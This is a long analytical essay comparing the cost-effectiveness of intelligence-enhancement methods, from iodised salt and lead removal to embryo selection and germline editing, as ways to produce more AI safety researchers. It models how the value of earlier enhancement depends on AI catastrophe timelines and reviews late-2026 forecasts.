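That is four or five times what a couple can realistically expect from embryo selection using the same score. But scientists would need to identify a chromosome without destroying it, then move it into a cell that can still become a healthy egg or sperm. The cell also needs the right epigenetic marks, chemical tags that control which genes are active. Lab-grown cells often lack the pattern an embryo needs. TsviBT also lists microfluidics, the handling of tiny volumes of liquid, which could help sort cells and chromosomes.

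### Editing the genome

The largest projected gains come from editing many genetic variants at once, in an embryo or in the cells that give rise to it. *How to Make Superbabies* argues that there is plenty of room for improvement because even a very intelligent person carries thousands of variants that lower IQ. It says that 300 edits, chosen using data from a million genomes with matching IQ scores, would be enough for an extraordinary result, and expects the gain from a given number of edits to grow as researchers collect more data.

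If the effects of edits simply add up, 300 edits would each have to add 0.2 points on average to raise IQ by 60 points. But a variant can predict IQ without affecting it, because it usually sits near another variant that does. Embryo selection still works in that case, since an embryo that inherits one variant usually inherits both, but editing the wrong one doesn't change IQ. If only half the edits hit variants that affect IQ, the gain falls from 60 points to 30. Porneso adds that almost all the variants used in such predictions lie in stretches of DNA with no known function, and that finding the ones that cause a difference is hard even with the best laboratory tools.

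Making hundreds of edits safely in one cell is a separate problem. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* reports that Herasight expects editing at many sites to be quite a few years away. Children with very large gains would also fall outside the range of people whose genomes scientists have studied. Rafe Kennedy, a donor to this work, says most people interested in it want to stop at children predicted to be a bit smarter than anyone who has ever lived. He thinks the predictions probably become unreliable at extremes, and that relying on them there could harm the child.

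### Budgets and dates for the stronger methods

Proponents of these methods have given timelines more readily than budgets. Benson-Tilsen founded the Berkeley Genomics Project with Rachel Reid to speed up reprogenetics. In its funding appeal, *accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*, he writes that strong germline engineering will probably be feasible within the next 5 to 20 years, because the core technologies don't look extremely difficult and there are multiple ways to achieve it. The children would then need about two more decades to grow up.

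The appeal is for up to two years of his salary, plus research contractors and events. This budget would pay for building a field rather than finishing a technology. In a later appeal, the Berkeley Genomics Project says that donors have covered its minimum needs and that it could put more money to good use. It also suggests that anyone giving more than $20,000 consider funding science directly. The project has organised conferences and begun a series of reports on chromosome selection. These may well be useful, but they give a donor little idea of what the laboratory work would cost.

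The cost per point of such research depends heavily on how many parents use the result. Suppose a $50 million programme has a 10% chance of bringing chromosome selection forward by a year, and 10,000 children a year would gain 20 points each, with their parents paying for the procedure. The expected gain is 20,000 points, at $2,500 each. With 100,000 children a year, the cost falls to $250 per point. The inputs are invented, but they illustrate how research could cost less per point than paying for births, even with a 90% chance of failure.

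### Adults

Raising the ability of living adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but no method has yet shown a large gain. Many genetic variants that affect intelligence probably do so while the brain is developing, so editing them in an adult may come too late. There is also no good way yet to deliver edits to enough brain cells, and TsviBT doubts that the effect could be large even if delivery were solved.

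Returning adult brain cells to a more childlike state might make learning easier, but it could also damage what a person already knows or cause mental illness. Companies are building better implants to connect brains to computers, but it isn't clear what to connect a brain to that would make a person much better at solving hard problems. Needing surgery would also slow adoption. More speculative ideas include transplanting edited neurons.

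Drugs and electrical stimulation are easier to try, but their effects are also easier to misjudge, because a treatment can raise test scores by keeping people awake, improving their mood or clearing up brain fog without making them any better at difficult thinking. Benson-Tilsen would like someone to develop tests that distinguish these effects from an improvement in difficult thinking. Until a method passes such a test, the expected gain from a programme for adults is too uncertain to put a price on.

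### Lead and iodine

The cheapest ways to raise IQ prevent losses in children who would otherwise develop normally. Lead, for example, damages the developing brain. *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intelligence* (Lanphear et al., 2005) pooled data on 1,333 children and found that an increase in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre was associated with a loss of 3.9 IQ points, or about half a point per microgram per decilitre.

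The commenter gave no source for the claim that the Lead Exposure Elimination Project can raise IQ for less than $1 per point, but it is plausible. A $500,000 campaign might persuade a country with 600,000 births a year to ban lead paint ten years earlier than it otherwise would have. If the ban lowered children's average blood lead by 0.2 micrograms per deciliter, each child would gain about 0.1 IQ points. Over ten years, the total gain would be 600,000 points, at 83 cents each. If the ban came only two years earlier, the cost would be about $4 per point. Enforcement and paint makers' costs would add to both figures. The true cost could therefore easily be five times higher than claimed, but even then lead removal would be hundreds of times cheaper per point than embryo selection.

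Adding iodine to salt looks about as cost-effective. *Iodine and Mental Development of Children 5 Years Old and Under* (Bougma et al., 2013) found that iodine deficiency lowers young children's IQ by 6.9 to 10.2 points. Iodising salt costs perhaps 5 to 10 cents per person per year, or $1.70 to $3.30 per birth in a country with 30 births per 1,000 people. If a third of the children would otherwise have been deficient, the average gain is 2.3 to 3.4 points, at a cost of 50 cents to $1.40 per point. Many countries already iodise most of their salt, so the remaining opportunities may be harder and more expensive.

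### Cost per point and cost per exceptional person

| Method | Cost per IQ point | Largest plausible gain | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iodine in salt, deficient areas | $0.50–$1.40 | 7–10 points per deficient child | Fairly high for the gain, moderate for the cost |
| Lead removal | About $1–$5 | About 4 points for a heavily exposed child | Moderate |
| Embryo selection, IVF already planned | $1,100–$2,400 | About 9 points | Moderate; no selected children tested |
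| Embryo selection, donor pays for IVF | $4,000–$8,600 | About 9 points | Moderate; no selected children tested |
| Chromosome selection | Unknown | About 20 points | Low |
| Repeated selection in cells | Unknown | About 30 points, or 65 with a much better score | Low |
| Germline editing | Unknown | 60 points or more | Very low |
| Adult enhancement | Unknown | No large gain shown | Very low |

A donor who only wanted to raise average IQ would fund only lead removal and iodine. Cost per IQ point is misleading for a donor who, like Benson-Tilsen, wants more exceptionally intelligent people. Doubling the gain much more than doubles the number of people above a high threshold, so 60 points for one child can be worth far more than one point for each of 60 children.

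The next table compares four cases. It assumes that the children would otherwise have had an average IQ of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and that the method moves the whole bell curve up. The $100,000 price for the two future methods is a guess and excludes research costs.

| Method, gain and cost per child | Cost per point | Cost per extra person above 145 | Cost per extra person above 175 |
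|---|---|---|---|
| Lead removal, 1 point for $1 | $1 | $3,000 | $8 million |
| Embryo selection, 4 points for $6,000 | $1,500 | $3.4 million | $7 billion |
| Chromosome selection, 20 points for $100,000 | $5,000 | $2.2 million | $800 million |
| Editing, 60 points for $100,000 | $1,700 | $120,000 | $630,000 |

Editing costs 1,700 times as much per IQ point as lead removal. Lead removal is also 40 times cheaper per person above 145, but editing would produce people above 175 for less than a tenth of what lead removal would cost. The bell curve is not very reliable at 175, but the change in ranking doesn't depend on the exact figures.

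Embryo selection does badly by every measure in the table. The cost per extra person with an IQ above 145 falls from $3.4 million to about $320,000 if the parents' children would have averaged 115 instead of 100, but that is still around a hundred times the figure for lead. Today's technology is therefore a poor buy even for a donor who wants exceptional people. The case for funding enhancement depends on methods that raise IQ several times as much, and on whether the people they produce would work on AI safety.

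## From higher ability to more work on AI safety

A higher IQ lowers AI risk only if somebody uses it for that purpose. Four numbers connect an ability gain to useful research:

R = B × d × f × w

B is the number of births per year for which parents use the technology, and d is the rise in the share of those children who reach some high level of ability. f is the share of people at that level who go into AI safety, and w is their output relative to that of a typical researcher. R is the number of researcher-equivalents that one year of births adds. Bringing a technology forward by a year adds roughly one more year of births, so R is also the benefit of a year's acceleration, before adjusting for children who grow up too late to contribute.

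### How a small gain changes the tail

On the standard bell curve, 0.135% of people have an IQ above 145. If selection raises the mean from 100 to 106, that threshold is 2.6 standard deviations above the mean instead of 3, and 0.466% of people exceed it, about 3.5 times the original share. The more realistic gain of 4 points multiplies the share by 2.3.

| Gain | Share above 145 | Multiplier | Share above 160 | Multiplier |
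|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 740 | 1 | 1 in 31,600 | 1 |
| 4 points | 1 in 320 | 2.3 | 1 in 10,600 | 3.0 |
| 6 points | 1 in 215 | 3.5 | 1 in 6,300 | 5.0 |
| 20 points | 1 in 21 | 35 | 1 in 260 | 120 |
| 60 points | 84% | 620 | 50% | 16,000 |

These multipliers are too high for embryo selection, because choosing the top-scoring embryo also makes the selected children more alike in IQ. With a score that explains 16% of the variance and ten embryos per couple, the standard deviation of their IQs falls from 15 to about 14.6, which lowers the multiplier for a 6-point gain from 3.5 to 2.8.

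The effect of selection also depends on the parents. If their children would have averaged 110 without it, 6 more points multiply the share above 145 by only 2.7. But this adds five times as many people above 145 as it would if the average were 100, because more of the children were already close to the threshold.

Few parents will use the technology at first, so the effect on a whole country is much smaller. If uptake is u and the multiplier among users is m, the national share above the threshold is multiplied by:

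1 + u × (m − 1)

| Uptake | 6-point gain | 20-point gain | 60-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of births | 1.002 | 1.03 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 1.02 | 1.3 | 7.2 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 4.4 | 63 |

The United States has about 3.6 million births a year, and about 4,900 of those children would be expected to have an IQ above 145. If 1% of the children gained 6 points through enhancement, 120 more a year would score above 145, and the national average would rise by 0.06 points, which no survey would detect. Shulman and Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in 2014, expecting embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. At the same 1% uptake, a 20-point gain would add about 1,700 people a year above 145, and a 60-point gain about 30,000.

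### How many parents would use it

For now, only families who use IVF can select embryos. ASRM's *For the First Time, More Than 100,000 Babies Born Through IVF* (2026) reports that 100,158 American babies were born through IVF in 2024. That is about 2.8% of births, up from 0.9% in 2000, according to *IVF and global birth rates*. If the share grew at the same rate for another 24 years, it would reach about 9%.

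Surveys suggest that a large minority of IVF patients might select for ability. *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos* (2023) asked Americans to imagine that they were already having IVF and could safely raise their child's chance of attending a top-100 college from 3% to 5%. Of the 6,823 respondents, 38% thought they were more likely than not to use a free screening service, according to the review *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*. If 38% of IVF families used screening, it would be used for about 1% of American births.

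That is probably too high for today's product, which isn't free. Another survey in the same review found 72–77% approval for selecting on health conditions but only 30–36% for traits. In *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening* (Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues, 2024), fewer people approved and more were unsure when they were shown concerns at the start of the survey instead of the end. In a poll for the Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC, 2025), an American advocacy group, four in five voters had at least some concerns about embryo screening.

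Parents who pay for a test may not act on the IQ result. In *Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for non-medical traits*, Awad, Colombatto and colleagues warn that what people say they are willing to do may not match which embryos they would choose to implant. In the interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, Jonathan Anomaly and the psychologist Russell Warne discuss why most parents don't just pick the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. Health is one competing aim, and a couple who give IQ half the weight in their choice will get less than the full IQ gain.

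Stronger methods could attract more parents because they offer more, but they may also meet more resistance. In *Singaporean attitudes to cognitive enhancement*, average willingness was 57% for embryo selection and 48% for gene editing. Editing was morally wrong according to 31% of respondents, compared with 20% for selection. But attitudes can change quickly once a technology works. Most Americans opposed IVF until the first IVF baby was born, and then most supported it.

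A reasonable range for American uptake is 0.3% to 10% of births, with 1% as a working figure. At the low end, about one in nine IVF families selects for ability. The high end requires either much wider use of IVF or a technology good enough that fertile couples would go through IVF, at about $15,000 a cycle, to get it.

### Does ability predict research output?

The best long-term evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which has followed more than 5,000 very able Americans since the 1970s. Most participants took the SAT, a college entrance exam, at 12 or 13, four or five years earlier than usual, because an ordinary school test would have been too easy to separate the top 1% from the top 0.01% (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006, *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*).

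Within that top 1%, people with higher scores were more likely to earn doctorates and hold patents. About 30% of those who scored at least 500 on either half of the SAT (roughly the top 1 in 200) earned doctorates, including law and medical degrees, compared with 50% of those who scored at least 700 (the top 1 in 10,000). In a later analysis of more than 2,300 participants, the odds of earning a doctorate were 3.6 times as high in the top quarter as in the bottom quarter, and the odds of holding a patent were 3 times as high. These ratios come from RIOT IQ's *Is very high intelligence more beneficial than moderately high intelligence*, a summary on a test company's website. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) conclude in *Intellectual Precocity* that there is no threshold beyond which more ability stops helping.

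Education doesn't explain all of this. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* compared 1,586 participants with others who had the same level of degree. Within each level, those with higher childhood maths scores were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication.

People in the top 1 in 10,000 for ability were less than twice as likely as those in the top 1% to have tenure at a major research university when surveyed. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) reports that 4.1% of the top-1% groups had such tenure about four decades after testing. The figure was 7.5% among SMPY's top 1 in 10,000 and 4.3% in a similar group from Duke University. Those two groups were younger at follow-up, so the real gap is probably wider.

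The gradient is steeper in technical fields. Of the men in SMPY's top-1% group, 1.6% earned a doctorate in mathematics or computer science. The figure was 4.2% in the top-1-in-200 group and 14.2% among those with maths scores in the top 1 in 10,000. That last group qualified on maths alone, so its figure exaggerates the effect of general ability.

Mathematical Olympiads provide a second source of evidence. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) tracked all 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad for the last time between 1981 and 2000. Contestants solve six problems for up to 42 points. Controlling for country and year, each extra point was associated with a one percentage point higher chance of earning a mathematics PhD, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. The standard deviation was 11 points, so a contestant who scored one standard deviation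 above another would have roughly a third more publications and 60% more citations.

The differences are larger at the very top. Gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as PhD graduates of top-ten departments. This factor is imprecise, because only about 0.2% of contestants, roughly nine people, ever won the medal.

This evidence is consistent with a researcher who gains about 20 points producing two or three times as much as a typical researcher. There is no comparable evidence for a gain of 60 points, because people at that level are too rare to study.

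### What the correlations leave open

People with high childhood scores usually have other advantages too. In *The IQ threshold hypothesis*, a reader of Stewart-Williams quotes the criticism that 95% of one SMPY group skipped grades or had some other form of accelerated schooling. Acceleration that common can't explain much of the variation within the group, but it could explain part of the group's success. In another SMPY analysis, participants with more science and maths opportunities before college later had more doctorates, patents and publications, even after some adjustment for maths ability. The review *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* warns that selection bias makes such effects hard to isolate.

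Enhancement would change a child's genes without changing the family or the school. If contestants' publications depend as much on good teaching as on talent, a gain in ability from enhancement will produce fewer publications than an equal difference in ability between contestants would predict. Agarwal and Gaule found that contestants from low-income countries published 34% less than contestants from rich countries with the same score, and received 56% fewer citations. The cause could be worse universities, different career incentives or more intensive training for the contest.

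Some of these measures also count prizes and posts that exist in fixed numbers. Higher ability makes an applicant more likely to get tenure, but raising every applicant's ability would not create more professorships. Papers and patents are better evidence of what raising everyone's ability would do, although journal space and grant funding are also limited.

Alignment research also differs greatly from the work these studies measured. Olympiad problems have known solutions that a good contestant can find within hours, while nobody knows whether some alignment problems have solutions, or how to recognise a correct one. This difference might make exceptional ability more valuable, and the Fields Medal figures are weak evidence that it does. It might also mean that progress depends on access to large models, on computing power or on AI companies acting on what researchers find, in which case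 more ability would help less.

### How many would choose AI safety

No study has measured what share of very able people work on AI safety, but it can be roughly estimated. About 170 million Americans are between 25 and 64, and if IQ follows a bell curve, about 230,000 of them score above 145. Roughly 3,000 people work in the field. If half of them live in the United States, and half of those score above 145, then 750 of the 230,000, or 0.3%, work on AI safety. Even if all 3,000 were Americans with scores above 145, the share would be only 1.3%.

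The share of people who work on AI safety could rise as the field grows, or if people of higher ability find the work more attractive. But even among the Olympiad contestants, who already spent their spare time on hard maths problems, only 22% took a PhD in mathematics. If a tenth of the 14% of SMPY men who took doctorates in mathematics or computer science had chosen AI safety, the share would have been 1.4%. A working figure of 1% is therefore generous by present standards, and 5% would be a large increase.

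### The price of one researcher

Suppose a donor pays for embryo selection to get more AI safety researchers. Producing one extra person with an IQ above 145 takes about 560 births, which cost about $3.4 million in total. If 1% of those extra people go into AI safety, each added researcher costs about $340 million.

| What the donor pays for | Cost per extra person above 145 | Cost per researcher, 1% enter | 5% enter |
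|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection, IVF already planned | $3.4M | $340M | $67M |
| Chromosome selection at $100,000 a child | $2.2M | $220M | $43M |
| Editing at $100,000 a child | $120,000 | $12M | $2.4M |
| Training an adult today | – | $51,000–$170,000 | – |

Lowering the threshold doesn't make embryo selection cost-effective. With the same test, an extra person above 130 costs only $320,000, but almost 4 million working-age Americans already score that high. If that group includes all 1,500 American safety researchers, 0.04% of its members work in the field. At that rate, each additional researcher would cost about $800 million.

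Including salaries narrows the gap. If ten years of work costs $1.5 million in salary, an adult trained today costs $1.7 million in total at the higher training price, and a researcher obtained through embryo selection costs about $340 million. The researcher obtained through selection would need to achieve 200 times as much to be as cost-effective, and the evidence on ability and output does not suggest a difference that large. A researcher obtained through editing would need to achieve only eight times as much, but this assumes a price of $100,000, which is a guess, and the donor would wait about two decades for the first researcher.

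Lead removal appears more cost-effective than the other methods. It produces an extra person with an IQ above 145 for about $3,000, or an extra researcher for $300,000 if 1% of them enter AI safety. But most of the children who would benefit live in poorer countries, where talented people are less likely to become researchers. If only 0.1% enter the field, an extra researcher costs $3 million, still about a hundredth of the cost through embryo selection.

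### When parents pay

A donor who funds research doesn't have to pay for each child. At 1% uptake in the United States, a year of chromosome selection would add 1,700 people with IQs above 145. If 1% of them went into AI safety, the field would gain 17 people. A year of editing would add about 300 researchers, and a year of embryo selection would add fewer than one.

If the invented $50 million programme had a 10% chance of bringing chromosome selection forward by a year, its expected cost would be about $30 million per researcher at 1% uptake. That is much cheaper than paying for the births but more expensive than training adults, even if each enhanced researcher is worth three typical ones. At 10% uptake, the cost falls to $3 million per researcher, or $1 million per researcher-equivalent. If the same programme could bring editing forward by a year, it would cost $1.6 million per researcher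 at 1% uptake and $160,000 at 10%.

These figures cover only American births. Adoption elsewhere would lower them, and Britain alone had more than 21,000 IVF babies in 2024, according to HFEA's *Fertility treatment 2024*. But editing is probably much harder than a project with a 10% chance of success for $50 million. So the case requires letting parents pay, and it also requires a large gain or high uptake, preferably both.

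### Other ways to help

Supporters reply that enhanced people could reduce the risk without joining the field. In the discussion of *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen suggests that they might persuade others not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or help groups reason better together. He also thinks that successful enhancement would show that humanity doesn't need to risk everything on AGI.

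One commenter doubted this last benefit. The commenter thought companies are building AGI because they expect it to be cheaper and more capable than even the cleverest people, and to arrive sooner, rather than because they fear a shortage of clever people. Another commenter thought society was unlikely to give up pursuing AGI even if enhancement showed that people don't really need it. Benson-Tilsen told the second commenter that he was quite uncertain about this and would like someone to study why developers pursue AGI and what might make them stop.

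The other routes matter more. Of the people in SMPY's top-1% groups, 2.3% became top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies and 2.4% became lawyers at major firms or organisations, so some enhanced people would probably reach positions with influence over AI. But even if ten times as many people helped in other ways as joined the field, embryo selection would still cost about $30 million per helpful person. Able people who are already adults can also help by these routes, and some enhanced people would use them to build more powerful AI.

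### Nothing makes them choose this work

Critics also point out that the children will have their own plans. One commenter thought that people whose rich, driven parents had told them from birth that they were superior might have "alignment problems" of their own. Another suggested that a charity could offer free cognitive enhancement on the condition that moral character is enhanced too, but admitted that this raises hard questions about who defines moral improvement.

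Benson-Tilsen rules out most ways of steering the children. He wants to keep his own motive, reducing AI risk, separate from the purposes for which parents use the technology, because he fears that people could otherwise use a supposed benefit to humanity to justify pressuring parents. He also thinks personality is much harder than intelligence to predict from genes. The SMPY evidence suggests that steering would be difficult anyway, since interests and the balance between maths, verbal and spatial ability help determine which field people enter. The women in the study earned doctorates at about the same rate as the men but more often chose medicine and the life sciences, and both sexes were satisfied with their careers.

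There is still some benefit, because even a 1% share adds up over many births, but a donor should compare creating able people with recruiting those who already exist. Raising the share of Americans with IQs above 145 who work on AI safety from 0.3% to 0.4% would add 230 people. At 1% uptake, embryo selection would need about 350 years of births to add as many, and chromosome selection would need about 14. Agarwal and Gaule suggest that fellowships for exceptionally talented young people in poorer countries wouldn't be particularly expensive, and some of those people could start work within a few years.

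Recruitment is limited, however, by how few people have extremely high ability. If IQ follows a bell curve, only about 50 working-age Americans score above 175. With 1% uptake, editing that added 60 points would produce more than 5,000 such people a year, and about 57 of them would enter AI safety at the 1% rate. Enhancement therefore has its clearest advantage if alignment needs ability that almost nobody now has and there is time for those children to grow up.

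## Estimating the cost of delay

Enhanced children can help only if they grow up before AI development reaches its outcome, good or bad. The one explicit published model of this delay is Benson-Tilsen's *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022), a short blog post with code. It estimates how much a plan for preventing AI catastrophe gains from starting a few years earlier. Its rule of thumb is that starting n years sooner lowers the risk by about n/2 or n/3 percentage points, or 3,300 to 5,000 microdooms per year. This is roughly right for some beliefs about when dangerous AI will arrive, but hundreds of times too high for others.

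### The model

The plan is to enhance children's intelligence and have them solve alignment when they grow up. It produces nothing useful for the first 20 years after the enhancement method works, because the children are still growing up. They then work through ten successive stages of research, each lasting two years on average, so the whole plan takes about 40 years. If the method first works in 2031, the enhanced researchers solve alignment in about 2071, give or take six years.

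An earlier start matters only if the catastrophe would have come after the early plan finished and before the late one did. Let a and b be the earlier and later starting times, in years from now. Let f(t) be the probability density that the plan takes t years, and F(u) the probability that catastrophe has happened by year u. Then:

gain = ∫ f(t) × [F(t + b) − F(t + a)] dt, from t = 0 to infinity

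For each possible duration, the term in square brackets is the chance that catastrophe falls between the two finishing dates. The integral averages this chance over all durations.

The post assumes a constant annual hazard, which reduces the integral to a formula that fits on one line. If λ = −ln(1 − annual hazard), the chance of getting through u years without catastrophe is e^(−λu). The bracket then equals e^(−λt) × (e^(−λa) − e^(−λb)), and the part with a and b doesn't depend on t, so it comes outside the integral. What remains is the chance that no catastrophe happens while the plan is running. Growing up contributes e^(−20λ). Each research stage has an exponentially distributed length with a mean of two years, so it contributes 1/(1 + 2λ), and there are ten of them:

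gain = (e^(−λa) − e^(−λb)) × e^(−20λ) × (1 + 2λ)^(−10)

With a 5% hazard, λ is 0.0513. Starting in 5 years instead of 10 gives:

0.175 × 0.358 × 0.377 = 0.0236

That is 2.36 percentage points, which the post gives as 0.023. The formula also reproduces the post's other results at 5%: 4.2 points for starting in 5 years instead of 15, 1.8 for 10 instead of 15, and 3.2 for 10 instead of 20.

### How the hazard changes the answer

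| Annual hazard | Median wait for catastrophe | Start in 5 years, not 10 | Start in 10 years, not 15 | Start in 10 years, not 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 3.1 points | 3.0 points | 6,100 microdooms |
| 2% | 34 years | 3.9 | 3.5 | 7,300 |
| 3% | 23 years | 3.7 | 3.1 | 6,700 |
| 5% | 14 years | 2.4 | 1.8 | 4,000 |
| 10% | 7 years | 0.43 | 0.26 | 630 |
| 20% | 3 years | 0.006 | 0.002 | 6 |
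| 30% | 2 years | 0.00005 | 0.00001 | 0.03 |

The benefit of starting in 5 years instead of 10 varies little when the annual hazard is between 1% and 5%. It is largest at about 2%, where the average wait for catastrophe is roughly as long as the plan takes. At lower hazards, there is less risk to remove in any five-year period. Above 5%, the benefit falls sharply because the world has to survive about 40 years before the plan can finish. Raising the hazard from 5% to 10% reduces the benefit by a factor of more than five, and raising it from 10% to 20% reduces it by a further factor of almost 70.

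Benson-Tilsen more recently estimated that a way out in 40 years instead of 50 is worth about a percentage point. This is the same calculation with a fixed finishing date and a 10% annual hazard (0.9^40 − 0.9^50 = 0.0096). He calls a 10% hazard extremely aggressive. At 20%, the same ten years are worth only about 120 microdooms.

All these figures assume that catastrophe is certain without the plan and that the enhanced researchers eventually succeed, so they need scaling down for both, as the post notes. If AGI had a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe without the plan, and the researchers had a 50% chance of success, the benefit would fall to an eighth. One year of acceleration at a 5% hazard would then be worth 500 microdooms instead of 4,000. The model also leaves out any harm enhanced people might do.

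Another assumption is that enough enhanced people work on the problem. At 1% uptake in the United States, a year of chromosome selection would add only about 17 AI safety researchers, so the ten stages might take much longer than 20 years. But enhanced people might make a difference before completing all ten stages. If they only had to reach age 20, starting in 10 years instead of 15 would be worth 1.7 points at a 10% hazard, compared with 0.26 in the original model.

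### Why one average timeline misleads

Few people believe that the hazard is exactly 10% or exactly 3%. Someone might think that AI is probably on course to become dangerous within a few years, but that present methods could also stall, or governments could hold development back for decades. Suppose this person puts 80% weight on a 30% annual hazard and 20% on a 3% hazard. Starting in 10 years instead of 15 is then worth:

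0.8 × 0.00000009 + 0.2 × 0.0314 = 0.0063

That is 0.63 percentage points, or about 6,300 microdooms, and practically all of it comes from the slow case. If the two hazards are averaged first, the result is 24.6% a year, and the formula then gives 1.8 microdooms. This is 3,500 times smaller, even though the person's beliefs are the same.

The median is just as misleading. The benefit of a project that takes 40 years depends on how likely the world is to reach the 2070s without a catastrophe, and the median contains almost no information about that. A median less than three years away, as in this example, is therefore not a conclusive argument against such a project. The hazard also changes as evidence comes in. If five years pass without a catastrophe, the slow case becomes more likely than the fast one, with a probability of 56%, and after ten years this rises to 87%.

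Five years of acceleration are worth roughly 3.1 percentage points times the weight on the slow case. If that weight is 5% instead of 20%, they are worth about 1,600 microdooms, and if it is 1%, about 310. A donor who expects AGI very soon can therefore still see some value in enhancement, though not much if they are 99.9% sure.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Many forecasters shortened their timelines in November 2026, mainly because of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). A team from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that it was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

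The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, reacted within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best ones without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

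A 35% to 65% chance over nearly 14 months is equivalent to a constant hazard of 31% to 60% a year. At that rate, starting enhancement in 10 years instead of 15 would avert less than a tenth of a microdoom. This calculation takes the forecast too literally, because AI that beats experts isn't itself a catastrophe, and the forecasters would surely revise their estimates if such AI hadn't arrived by 2030. Still, the forecast suggests that a 40-year plan would probably come too late unless somebody slows AI down.

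Others are nearly as worried. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration of AI research compounds. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz himself puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

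These forecasts rely heavily on evidence that outsiders can't inspect, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 if it includes other companies' models. The forecasts have also moved so far in three months that they could move back. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that their timelines had hardly changed. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up they now infer from METR's work.

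The most detailed objection is Tadepalli's *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). He argues that METR's evidence is about automating AI research, whereas people with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from automated AI research to AI that is better than experts at everything. He also thinks Anthropic probably gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration.

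Tadepalli also doubts the reported gains in productivity. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said AI made them up to 12 times faster. He calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade-off, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their headcount, or 30% of their team's computing power, to use current models instead of an older one, which he calculates implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

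Benson-Tilsen's case against short timelines is more general. He rejects confident forecasts such as a more than 80% chance of AGI within 15 years, which corresponds to a constant hazard of about 10% a year. In his view, current models got most of their abilities by copying what humans had already worked out, so their rapid improvement is weak evidence that they can produce good new ideas. He adds that AI mostly speeds up coding, which was never the bottleneck in the most important research. His only published numbers are older and come from TsviBT (2023), *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, which gives a 3% to 10% chance of AGI within 10 to 15 years and 40% to 45% in the 45 years after that, with a median around 2075.

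In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the general public had all underestimated it. Company leaders overestimated it, but only slightly. This is a good reason to give the slow case less weight, though 18 months of fast progress can't rule out a plateau or a ban.

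The philosopher Toby Ord's view falls between these two. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he argues that nobody has enough evidence to predict precisely when AI will have transformative effects, so people should plan for a wide range of dates. *Monday AI Radar 18* gives his 80% range as 3 to 100 years. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he thought transformative AI was likely a decade away. A lognormal curve with his 80% range has a median of about 17 years and gives a 2% chance that AGI arrives between 50 and 55 years from now.

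| Belief about dangerous AI | Value of starting in 10 years, not 15 |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, read as a constant hazard | Under 0.1 microdooms |
| 80% within 15 years, constant hazard | 0.24 points |
| 80% weight on a 30% hazard, 20% on 3% | 0.63 points |
| Ord's range, as a lognormal curve | About 2 points |
| Benson-Tilsen's 2023 numbers | 4–5 points |

These values are all conditional on AGI causing a catastrophe and the plan working, so they need to be scaled down as before, but the rows would still differ. Benson-Tilsen's enthusiasm for enhancement follows from his timelines, just as the indifference of people who expect superintelligence next year follows from theirs.

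### When human research stops mattering

Even without a catastrophe, enhanced researchers could become irrelevant because AI does the research better. The hazard in the model should therefore include the yearly chance of this. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 3% a year and, independently, the chance that AI takes over alignment research is 10% a year. The combined hazard is 12.7%, and starting in 10 years instead of 15 is worth at most 0.08 points, compared with 3.1 when catastrophe is the only hazard. The benefit is smaller still if AI researchers might solve alignment themselves.

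AI couldn't replace human researchers in October 2026, at least in a test by the research group Epoch AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by adapting existing methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

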